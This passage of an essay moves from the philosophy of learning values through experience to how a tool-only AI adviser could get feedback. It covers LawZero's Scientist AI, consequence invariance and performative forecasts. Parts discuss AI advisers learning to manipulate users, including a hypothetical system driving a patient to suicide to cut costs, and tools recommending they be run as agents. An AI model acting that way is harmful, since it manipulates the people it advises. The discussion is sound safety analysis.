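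In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown says the British abolitionist campaign began when it did because the American Revolution and its aftermath had created a new political and moral climate. So a movement may grow for reasons other than people learning from experience, and its success doesn't prove that they did.

### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

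The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they could not learn any other way. A person who has only seen black and white can't know what red looks like, however much she reads about it. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar, and that it may also change what the parent cares about.

Suppose a woman wants to decide whether to have a child in the usual way, by comparing how good each life would be for her. She can't know how good life as a parent would be until she is one, so she can't make the comparison. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like.

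She could also ask some parents. There is evidence that other people's reports can be more useful than imagination. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues asked women students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they saw his photograph and profile. A second experiment found the same pattern when 88 students predicted how they would react to a classmate's evaluation of them. In both experiments, people wrongly expected information about the event itself to be more useful.

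Paul has two replies about choices that, unlike a speed date, change a person's life. First, reports describe how other people responded, and the woman may be different. More reports from people like her would reduce this problem but not remove it. Second, if she chose by statistics, she would not be deciding from her own point of view. This may be a good reason for her not to rely on statistics, but it doesn't suggest that relying on them would lead her to a worse life.

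Paul's most difficult example is the choice of whether to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say they love it and that you can't understand until you try. But becoming vampires also changed what they enjoy. If you try it and love it too, you will have learned what it is like, but you still won't know whether your old self was right to object to drinking blood. Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we compare two pleasures by asking people who know both. This works for poetry and card games, because people can go back and forth between them, but it works badly for an experience that permanently changes the people we would have to ask.

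### Why living well may give no clear signal

Paul's problem concerns a few large decisions, but Daniel Jacobson raised a more general one in 2005. He accepts that people may learn kindness much as they learn a skill. However, he doubts that they can learn wisdom this way, because a wise person must also know what to do when kindness conflicts with honesty or justice. Swartwood (2013), in *Cultivating Practical Wisdom*, sets out the objection as follows:

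1. If wisdom is an expert skill, some people must have a realistic chance of acquiring it by practising and learning from what happens to them.
2. They have that chance only if they can get adequate feedback on their decisions about what to do, all things considered.
3. There is no way to get such feedback.
4. Therefore wisdom is not an expert skill.

The third step is the controversial one. A chess player who makes a bad move tends to lose, whatever she or anyone else thinks of the move. But suppose someone has to decide whether to report a friend's misconduct at work. Afterwards she may feel guilty or proud, and her colleagues may praise or shun her, but these reactions only reflect the standards she and they already have. If both sets of standards are wrong in the same way, nothing that happens will reveal the mistake. Swartwood compares this to learning chess only from what the audience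 shouts.

Swartwood rejects several easy answers. One is that people can learn from the wise, but they would first have to recognise who is wise, and many apparent experts in fields such as stock picking do no better than anyone else. Another comes from the Chinese philosopher Mengzi, who thought that all people have good impulses to build on, such as alarm at seeing a child about to fall into a well. He replies that people can't learn from such impulses how far to extend them.

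A third answer is that people can make their judgments consistent with one another. Swartwood's counterexample is James, a young man who is torn about giving money to beggars. Over the years, perhaps because he works in the service industry, he comes to think that people should rely more on themselves. He learns no new facts about beggars and hears no new argument, but his sympathy fades and he no longer feels torn. His views are now more consistent. He may think he has grown wiser when he has only become less kind, and after decades of living by his values he still does not know which has happened.

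### Feedback on how one reasons

Swartwood's own answer is that people can get feedback on how they form their judgments. They can ask whether they looked for evidence on only one side, whether they believe something only because others expect them to, and whether they considered how a decision would feel to the people affected. James, for example, could ask whether serving rude customers taught him anything about beggars. Most people accept these standards whatever they think about begging, so the standards can correct those views.

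One could object that standards of good reasoning may be as parochial as the judgments they are meant to correct. Swartwood imagines a woman who, like her neighbours, predicts which marriages will last by watching the flight of birds. Doing this more carefully would not improve her predictions. Swartwood replies that she could think about what makes any method of prediction good, look for one that holds up under repeated observation, and so stop using birds to predict marriages.

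The reply is less convincing for wisdom than for marriages, because the woman can count how many couples stay together and James has nothing similar to count. Swartwood says the two cases are not identical and that all reasoning has to start from some inherited standards. He also grants that this kind of feedback can't produce wisdom by itself. James can learn from it that he changed his mind for a bad reason, but not how much he should give.

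Others have since raised the objection in a different form. Stichter (2023) treats wisdom as critical reflection on our conceptions of a flourishing life. In earlier work that Swartwood quotes, he argued that living well is a vague goal and that people who change their priorities may not find out for a long time whether they were right to. In *Practice for Wisdom*, Swartwood answers with a method he finds in Gandhi's writings.

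A maimed calf was dying in agony at Gandhi's ashram, and a surgeon said that nothing could save it. Gandhi and the ashram's committee had it killed painlessly. A neighbour objected that nobody has the right to take life. Gandhi replied that this principle would also forbid using disinfectants, or killing a man who was murdering people with a sword. He compared killing the calf to a surgeon cutting a patient to relieve suffering. His critics answered that we don't kill people for being ill. Gandhi agreed about ordinary illness, but said he would see no violence in ending the life of a friend who was dying in agony and beyond help.

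He found it harder to decide about monkeys that were destroying the ashram's fruit and vegetables, because killing them would not be for their own good. He eventually allowed unavoidable harm done to sustain one's own body or protect those in one's care, but only after trying every alternative. Swartwood thinks that comparing cases like this shows people what a value requires, how it fits with their other values, and sometimes whether to give it up.

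This is useful, but it is feedback in a wider sense than what Jacobson's chess player gets, because Gandhi checked his judgments against other judgments, not against how things turned out. Swartwood had also used James to argue that consistency is not enough. His later method allows for challenges from opponents and from new experience, and much of the correction probably has to come from these. Still, an adviser who had never killed a calf could do everything Gandhi did in this argument, including seeing that the neighbour's principle rules out disinfectant, although somebody did have to examine the calf.

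In *Wisdom*, Tsai also rejects the feedback objection. He argues that the goal of virtue is as vague as the goal of wisdom, so either both are skills or neither is. If he is right, anyone who accepts that kindness is a skill, as Jacobson does, should accept that wisdom is one too. Another reply, which Swartwood summarises, is that some people become experts even where cues are unreliable, so feedback may not be strictly necessary. This reply looks weak, because Kahneman and Klein found that professionals in such settings are often overconfident and perform poorly.

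Tsai's other reply is that living well breaks down into smaller goals on which people get feedback. A man who values friendship can notice that nobody calls him any more. But he could succeed at friendship and at work and still have given his children too little time, and he can't learn how to divide his time among these goals from his success at each one. Tsai holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that his attitudes succeed overall, which would make progress easier to measure. Yet Mill imagined achieving everything he was working for and felt nothing. Tsai could answer that Mill also wanted to enjoy his life, so not all of his attitudes would have succeeded.

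Neither philosopher's replies replace what a person learns from how her life feels to her. She usually gets this information first and in the most detail. But others can learn it too, since she can describe it and a friend may notice that a job is making her miserable before she admits it. It is also only part of what she needs to judge her values. A slave trader may find his life satisfying, and the most important feedback on his values comes from the people he enslaves.

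Good advice would help a friend who followed it just as much if the adviser lived foolishly. Some would still say that an adviser who relied on other people's feedback could not be wise. *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well* (Tsai, 2023) quotes Robert Nozick's remark that we would not call someone wise who gave good advice but lived foolishly, which is probably true of how people use the word.

### Bentham's conclusions ahead of practice

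If people had to live by a value before they could judge it, nobody could reliably reach a new moral conclusion at a desk. Bentham seems to have done so at least twice. In one case, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he argued that the law should protect animals. He pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby, and argued that what matters in any case is whether a creature can suffer. Britain passed its first law against cruelty to farm animals in 1822.

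Around 1785, Bentham also wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, then a capital crime in England. He examined the harms that people said it caused. Some writers claimed that it made men weak, and he answered that it had been common among the Greeks and Romans, who were formidable soldiers. He found no harm that could justify the punishment, and concluded that people supported it largely out of disgust. He did not dare to publish the essay, which first appeared in print in 1978, 11 years after England legalized such acts for adults in private.

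Bentham did not need to live under his proposed laws to work out that they would be better, but he did draw on experience. He knew about Greek and Roman soldiers from historians, he knew from his own life that pain is bad, and he could see that animals react to injury much as people do. So his essays show that someone making a practical judgment can rely on records of what other people did and felt, but not that he could have reached these conclusions by argument without such records.

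We should also choose examples carefully. People remember these arguments partly because later generations agreed with them, and arguments that had bad results are easier to forget. In the early nineteenth century, reformers in Pennsylvania reasoned that criminals would reflect and repent if they were kept away from the bad influence of other prisoners. In 1829 the state opened a prison in Philadelphia that held every inmate in solitary confinement. Charles Dickens visited it in 1842, talked to the prisoners, and decided that the treatment was worse than torturing the body. The reformers meant well, but they had little evidence about what years of isolation do to people. Somebody had to suffer it before anyone could know, but Dickens could learn from the prisoners without being isolated himself.

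Bentham's record may show that argument alone answers some questions about value better than others. His view that suffering is bad worked well when he extended it to horses, but his view that pleasures differ only in amount failed, if Anderson is right, when James Mill brought up a son by it. Almost everyone has a good idea of what pain is like, so a writer can make much of the case for ending a familiar kind of suffering by argument. It is harder to predict whether a new way of life will be good, because that depends on many things at once and few people have tried it.

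### What testimony carries and what it loses

Someone who has not lived by a value can still learn a good deal about it, mainly from the testimony of people who have. They can say whether they are glad they chose that life, what went wrong and what they would do differently. A reader can compare thousands of these reports and so learn about ways of life that one person usually can't try in a single lifetime.

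Testimony is less good at conveying what an experience is like. A reader may learn that most parents find the first months exhausting without being able to imagine that exhaustion. This matters more if she has to recognise it in someone who describes it badly than if she only has to know how bad it usually is and what helps. The adviser at the fire has a similar problem when guessing what a firefighter means by "spongy".

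Testimony can also mislead because of who gives it. Suppose 1,000 people join a commune. After five years 400 are still there, and 360 of them are glad they joined. Of the 600 who left, 60 are glad. A visitor who asks only the current members will hear that 90% are glad, when 420 of the original 1,000 are, or 42%. Living there doesn't protect a member from the same mistake if she judges from the people around her. She would also have to find the people who left.

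Those with the most to report may also be unable to report it. Animals can't testify, and masters punished slaves who spoke out. When Clarkson wrote his essay in 1785, he had to rely mainly on what traders and travellers had written. Olaudah Equiano, who said that slavers had kidnapped him in Africa as a child, published his account in 1789, after buying his freedom.

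## How a period limited to tool AI could get the feedback it needs

Clarkson could learn about the slave trade at his desk because other people had seen it and written down what they found. AI systems in a tool-only period would similarly get feedback on their advice only if people reported the results. Their judgment would therefore depend on how people organised that reporting, as well as on how developers built the systems.

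### What people have proposed

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, while the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky's tool would calculate which action best served some aim, then show the user that action, its likely results and the main alternatives. He was criticising researchers who assumed that powerful AI would act on its own.

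Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, turned the idea into a policy in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes mainly from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to ban these systems, partly by capping computing power, and to favour tools that lack at least one of the three properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, so Aguirre would presumably allow it. His version of a tool-only period would therefore allow some systems that learn by acting.

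The most detailed design comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal to build his Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scientist AI's central part, the predictor, would learn.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero's system would learn mostly from things people have written, which are often wrong. Before training, a program would therefore rewrite each text as a statement that is definitely true. If an accident report describes a floor as spongy, the record becomes "a firefighter reported that the floor felt spongy". The system then assigns a probability to the claim that the floor was weak. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts from the start. When someone asks a factual question, the system should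 then answer with what is probably true, which may differ from what a person would probably write.

Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities come close to those of an ideal reasoner who starts with no strong opinions and updates on all the records. Another component generates facts that might explain a record, and the predictor estimates how likely they are. Ordinary code then releases an answer unless the predictor estimates that doing so carries too high a risk of harm.

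The most important feature for feedback is what LawZero calls consequence invariance, which means developers must not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. They may not even compare saved versions by how accurate their predictions proved after release. If a hospital follows the predictor's advice and the patient recovers, developers can add the recovery to the data for a later training run, but they can't count it as a success for the current predictor.

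*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the system to a theoretical scientist who tries to understand the data but plans no experiments. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) adds that if two theories fit the past equally well, the system averages their predictions and does not look for a way to tell them apart. People could still use its predictions to choose a trial, as with the hospital's drug.

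LawZero accepts these limits to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. Bengio illustrates the reasoning with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, someone who moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning. Bengio thinks a predictor would need a similar run of coordinated errors to mislead people well enough to gain power, and that training is very unlikely to produce those errors if nothing rewards them.

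Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly generated ones with about the same training error. The second is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. These figures are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The proof also doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data, so a predictor could be safe in this sense and still give poor advice.

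The same predictor could also run an agent. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio said a program could query it for the probability that each possible action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then use those probabilities to choose an action. He believes such an agent can have the same kind of safety guarantee, though the July paper's proof doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as part of a larger system in which other parts check its estimates and control what happens. A rule for a tool-only period would have to cover the program that takes the actions, since a tool and an agent could use the same predictor.

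### Why agents might learn more than tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. A tool loses time whenever it waits for a person to approve something. An agent can also learn faster by choosing its own data, calculations and experiments, just as a student who picks the exercises she is worst at will usually learn faster than one who gets exercises at random.

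A system limited to giving advice can still make some choices about its own learning, such as which old accident reports to study next or how long to spend on a question, because these affect nothing outside the computer. The restriction hinders learning when the most useful data don't exist yet and people have to collect them, especially if the experiment itself would take only a second.

Gwern's point about value is harder to answer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that developers are making AI more agentic because their customers want it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan using its owner's resources might recommend running the tool itself as an agent, since it is the most capable of those resources. Even if tools gave equally good advice, firms that let AI act could overtake firms that waited for people to act. A tool-only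 period would probably have to be enforced, as Aguirre assumes in proposing limits on computing power.

### Learning from what other people do

Suppose a country's employment offices use an AI adviser that never acts. A caseworker asks it about a 50-year-old man who has just lost his factory job. She could send him on a retraining course or help him apply for jobs straight away.

The caseworker decides what the question is and which facts to mention before the system sees anything. She noticed the man's face fall when she brought up the course, but she might not write that down. This is the same loss as with the spongy floor, and the system could recover only part of it by asking her a question or two before answering. But the system gets questions like hers from every office in the country, and can learn which details most of them leave out.

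The system then gives advice and records a forecast for each option, along with the date and the information it had. It might give the man a 55% chance of being in steady work a year later if he takes the course and 45% if he doesn't. Caseworkers rarely write down what they expect, so hindsight can change their memory of it, but anyone can see when a dated forecast fails. However, the forecasts cover only the options that someone thought of, and a caseworker might remember halfway through the meeting that a nearby garage is hiring a mechanic.

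The caseworker decides, and she and the man carry out the decision. If she has no strong preference, the office could choose at random, so that later comparisons aren't distorted by who gets sent on courses. The office could also give more weight to the scores of rarely chosen options, to discourage the system from distorting its forecasts. At this stage, the system mainly loses the ability to follow up. If the man struggles in the second week, the caseworker can phone the tutor and change the plan, but the system may receive only a record that he took "the course". In return, it gets data on the same advice carried out in hundreds of ways, including some that no single caseworker would have tried.

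A year later, tax records show whether the man has a job. The caseworker may have known within a month that he was bored, which the records will never show. But the records include clients who never come back, while she hears mainly from those who do. Clients who found good jobs have no reason to return, so she could easily become too pessimistic about the course.

Finally, the developers add the results to the data and train a new version. A caseworker who realises she has made a mistake can avoid it the next morning, while the system will repeat its mistake in every office until the new version is ready. Every office then gets the correction at once, whereas most of what a caseworker has learned is lost when she retires.

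### How many decisions it takes to learn something

Suppose that 60% of laid-off factory workers normally find steady work within a year, and that following the system's advice would raise this to 70%. A caseworker with 20 such clients a year would then expect 14 of them to find steady work instead of 12. But even without the advice, there is a 25% chance that 14 or more would do so in any one year, so one good year is very weak evidence that the advice helps.

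Statisticians usually ask for a test that has only a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The values that go with these percentages are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of clients she needs is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 180.

An office that sees 20 such clients a year needs nine years to reach 180. By then different factories will be hiring, and the clients from the first year may no longer be comparable with those from the last. Five hundred such offices together would reach 180 in about a week, though they would still have to wait a year for the results.

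This calculation assumes that the offices already know the usual rate is 60%. If they have to measure it too, by choosing at random which clients get the advice, they need about 356 people in each group. One caseworker would take nearly 36 years to see enough clients, but 500 offices together would take under four weeks.

But a caseworker also learns from the reasons clients give her. If three clients tell her that they left the course because the bus stopped running, she knows what went wrong and can do something about it. A system that receives only the results might need hundreds of cases to detect that the course had become less useful, and the results still wouldn't show why. Offices could fix much of this by recording clients' reasons as well as their results.

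### Rewarding results or scoring predictions

Developers also have to decide what the new version should get better at. If they rewarded advice according to how many clients were in work afterwards, the system would learn directly what helps. But its advice affects the world only through the people who read it, so training would also reinforce any influence on them that raised that number. For example, the system might learn to describe retraining as hopeless, because discouraged clients take the first job on offer.

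A comment in an online discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, gives an extreme hypothetical example of this, in which a system has to rid a patient of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system predicts that the patient will kill himself if he is told he will soon die in terrible pain. It tells him this, and his suicide eliminates the disease at no cost.

Developers can avoid rewarding such influence by training the system only to predict outcomes in a fixed set of records, as LawZero intends. The system still learns from what happened to earlier clients, but no version of it is rewarded for having changed those outcomes. The drawback is that its training doesn't make it look for better options. It could correctly estimate the man's chance at 55% with the course and 45% without, but not mention an apprenticeship that would give him 75% unless someone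 thought to ask about it. LawZero's design includes a component that suggests options for the predictor to assess, which should help, but the predictor will have little data on an option that hardly anyone has tried.

Customers could bring back some of the selection pressure that developers had removed. Suppose ten firms sell advisers trained only on fixed records, and the employment offices keep the adviser whose clients do best. This selects for influence as well as accuracy. But compared with choosing at random, choosing the best of ten can increase the chance of getting a manipulative adviser at most tenfold. If manipulative advisers are as rare as Bengio thinks, this hardly matters. Training on results is more dangerous because it can apply similar pressure millions of times.

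### Forecasts that change what they predict

Scoring a system only on accuracy isn't always safe either, because some forecasts change the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction. The standard example is a bank that will survive if depositors trust it and fail if they don't. If everyone believes the forecasting system, its forecast can determine whether the bank survives.

| Forecast that the bank will fail | What depositors do | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier loss |
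|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Leave their money in | 2% | 0.0196 |
| 99% | Take their money out | 99% | 0.0099 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since each brings about the chance it states. But the system scores better if it announces the collapse and so causes it. Developers who trained it on the accuracy of its public forecasts would reward it for making the world more predictable, whether or not that made the world better.

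A simple way to remove this incentive is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody heard its forecast. Critics of Bengio's earlier proposal object that such a system would be less accurate because it would be describing a world it isn't in. They seem right, since people want forecasts so they can act on them. A system that left out the effect of its forecasts could correctly predict that the bank would be safe if nobody heard any forecast, but be badly wrong about what would happen after a public warning.

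LawZero's 2026 papers aim to have the system account for its forecasts' influence without being rewarded for it. Fornasiere and colleagues would train it on questions such as "what would be the probability of this event if you answered 2%?", and then ask the same for other answers. The system would learn that a forecast of 99% starts a bank run, but would not be rewarded for starting one. Bengio and colleagues would then have separate program code choose between the self-consistent forecasts by published, checkable rules, such as preferring the safer one, which for the bank is 2%. This largely answers the critics in principle. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the system answers such questions accurately is an open problem, and few records exist of how people react to a forecaster that everyone believes.

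Sometimes no single forecast would be accurate once announced. Suppose inspectors will repair a bridge only if its forecast chance of collapse is above 50%. The bridge has an 80% chance of collapsing without repairs and a 5% chance with them. If the system announces 50% or less, the actual chance will be 80%, and if it announces more than 50%, the actual chance will be 5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code could then release roughly the number closest to the chance that would result from announcing it. Here that is 50%, which is 30 points too low, while 51% would be 46 points too high. But at 50% nobody repairs the bridge. The proposal's safety check might prevent this, but it would be simpler to announce that the chance is 80% without repairs and 5% with them, which stays true whatever the inspectors do.

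Separate forecasts for each option, which the employment offices were already recording, therefore avoid much of the problem, but not all of it. If the man hears that he has only a 20% chance of finishing the course, the forecast itself may lead him to give up.

### Who makes good use of advice

The people who receive the advice have to judge when to follow it, and some may do this better than others. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports a December 2024 experiment with 976 managers who had, on average, about four years of management experience. Each wrote a plan for a profitable technology company that would halve food waste in restaurants within five years. They then revised the plan alone, with the language model GPT-4o, or with a system of three GPT-4o assistants that encouraged them to explain why the plan should work. Two experts rated every plan from one to five without knowing who had received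 help.

The table compares managers who had help with similar managers who revised alone.

| Managers | Help | Change in experts' rating | Change in the manager's own estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | GPT-4o | +0.26 | +1.7 points |
| All 976 | Three assistants | −0.03 | +3.3 points |
| 184 with ten or more years as managers | GPT-4o | +0.20 | +0.8 points |
| 184 with ten or more years as managers | Three assistants | +0.42 | +4.0 points |
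| 113 with PhDs | GPT-4o | +0.55 | +4.7 points |
| 113 with PhDs | Three assistants | +0.16 | +8.4 points |

Only two changes in the experts' ratings were statistically significant at the 5% level: the gain for all managers with GPT-4o, and the gain for experienced managers with the three assistants. Managers with PhDs became much more optimistic after using the three assistants, but their plans did not clearly improve. Of the managers with PhDs, 64% asked only one question, and many handed the task to the system. Experienced managers more often asked the system to assess or refine what they had written.

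According to the paper's summary, experienced managers improved without becoming overconfident. The paper's figures make this doubtful, because these managers' confidence rose by 0.385 points on a seven-point scale compared with experienced managers who had no help, and this increase was also statistically significant. The groups were small once the researchers divided them by type of help, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. Nobody started any of the companies, so "improved" means only that two experts preferred the plans.

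If experience does help people use advice, a long tool-only period could gradually leave them with less of it. These managers had gained most of their experience before they had AI advice. Someone who follows a system's recommendations from her first day at work will act and see results, but may get little practice in judging. In the experiment, people who used either system also became more inclined to rely on AI. Employment offices could guard against this by asking caseworkers to record their own forecasts before seeing the system's. This would keep the caseworkers in practice and show the offices which caseworkers to trust when they disagree with the system.

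### Whether a reflecting society could still experiment

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for a long reflection. Ord thinks humanity should begin one only after reducing its risk of extinction to a low level. Estimates of how long the reflection would take range from centuries to a million years.

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objects that irreversible change is normal. Many small choices, each reversible on its own, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require far more central control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to talking without acting. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

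Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* raises a related problem. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, but whether to have one is the kind of question people should decide during the reflection. Stocker also doubts that philosophers do better work away from the pressures of real life. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and thinkers in a long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on.

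Ord's proposal for a period of reflection only requires people to hold back from irreversible steps, so they could still run trials that they can end. A few communities could try a different way of raising children or sharing property, with volunteers, a fixed end date and a survey that includes everyone who leaves. Other communities could stay as they are for comparison. If the reflection stopped all change instead, people could still study the record of earlier experiments in living, but they would lose nearly all feedback about new ones.

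A long reflection would have unusually good conditions for such trials. If everyone agreed on what counted as success and knew that 60% of communities normally achieved it, 180 communities would be enough to detect a rise to 70%. With 5,000 people in each, the trial would involve 900,000 people, less than 0.01% of a population of 10 billion. It could last 30 years, longer than commanders or managers can wait for a result, and 10,000 years would leave time for more than 300 such trials in succession.

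Hanson's objection still applies in part to trials. If one went well, other communities would want to copy it, and soon there might be none left to compare it with and the change might be hard to reverse. Stopping them would take the kind of power that worries Hanson. Ending a trial also wouldn't undo its effects on the people in it, since children who grew up in such a community would have learned to judge it by its own standards. Limiting the size and number of trials would reduce these problems but also slow down learning.

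Advice from AI could distort the reflection in another way. Suppose people ask a trusted system what humanity will value after a thousand years of careful thought. If they believe the answer, they may move towards it, so several quite different answers could each come true. As in the bank example, the forecast can help make itself true, but here people can't choose the safer forecast without already knowing which values are better. Bengio and colleagues say their system isn't guaranteed to reach the moral truth. It would record "torture is wrong" as something a particular person said. The system could more safely tell people how many members of a community later regretted joining and what reasons they gave.

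### Choices that people make only once

Some choices can't be tried out first. If humanity sends self-copying probes to other stars, it can't call them back, and it may not learn for thousands of years whether this was a mistake. The commander's advantage over the well-read adviser came from experience with hundreds of fires, but nobody has comparable experience with launching such probes. Neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition holds here for anyone. A tool's lack of experience is therefore a much weaker reason to prefer human judgment about these choices than about fires.

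People can make such choices badly even when they know the subject well. In 1935 Australian sugar scientists released cane toads to control beetles that were damaging the crop. They knew a lot about sugar cane and had read encouraging reports from other countries that had tried the toads. The toads did little to control the beetles, spread across northern Australia and poisoned many of the animals that ate them. Nobody has been able to remove them, so even clear feedback came too late to be of use.

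Parts of the decision were testable, though. A trial in a fenced field could have shown that the toads ate few of the beetles, but not how far the toads would spread. Practitioners keep some of their advantage on testable parts. For example, an engineer who has built many spacecraft will know how they tend to fail. An AI adviser can study the records of every comparable decision, from new constitutions to introduced species, while a person might take part in only one or two. But those records are few and differ greatly, so the adviser would have reason to be unsure too.

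When nobody's judgment is reliable, people have a reason to wait, but only if they will learn something in the meantime. Suppose a choice has a 70% chance of being good, with a value of 100, and a 30% chance of being bad, with a value of −100. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average. If trials of its parts would eventually show for certain which it was, people could go ahead only in the good case, and waiting would be worth 70 minus any loss from the delay. If nothing they learned could change their minds, waiting would be worth 40 minus that loss. If trials would reveal half of the bad cases and raise no false alarms, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 55 before subtracting the loss, so it would be better than acting now if the loss were less than 15.
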